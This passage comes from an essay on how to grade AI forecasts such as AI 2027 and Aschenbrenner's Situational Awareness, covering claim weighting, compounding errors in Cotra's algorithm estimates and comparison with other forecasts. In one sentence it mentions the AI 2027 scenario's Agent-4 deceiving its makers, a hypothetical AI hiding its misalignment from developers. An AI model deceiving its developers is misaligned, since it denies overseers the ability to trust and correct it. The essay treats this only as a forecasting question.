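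An independent grader would fix the list of claims, the measures and their weights before looking at the results. The weights should reflect how much the conclusion depends on each claim. Alexander's retrospective on an older forecast by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which a reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quoted, shows why. Cotra came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy, but she had algorithms improving by 30% a year when the true rate was about 200%. Over five years, those rates compound to a 3.7-fold and a 243-fold improvement. An average over her inputs would have looked respectable even though the forecast was far off. The most important input in *AI 2027* is how much AI speeds up AI research, which is also one of the hardest to measure.

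Another reader of the February post pointed out that nobody can yet grade the claims about alignment. People can measure revenue and test scores, but they can't check whether a model is aligned until something goes badly wrong. The 75% pace therefore describes the parts of the story that are easiest to count, not the probability that Agent-4 would deceive its makers.

A good grader would also compare the scenario with other forecasts. Todd did some of this and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI more than most experts had. He ranked *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, but his evidence for its overall pace was the team's own figure of 70% to 90%. The comparison should include important events that a forecast left out, which grading only the forecast's own claims would miss. For example, the scenario's 2026 chapters contain no breakthrough in mathematics,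 but Todd writes that AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. The median respondent in a 2024 survey of AI researchers hadn't expected that until about 2054.

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, who also predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three major predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to judge, and states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. Grading "China Wakes Up" the same way would mean naming a date after which the prediction that China's AI projects merge counts as wrong instead of late.
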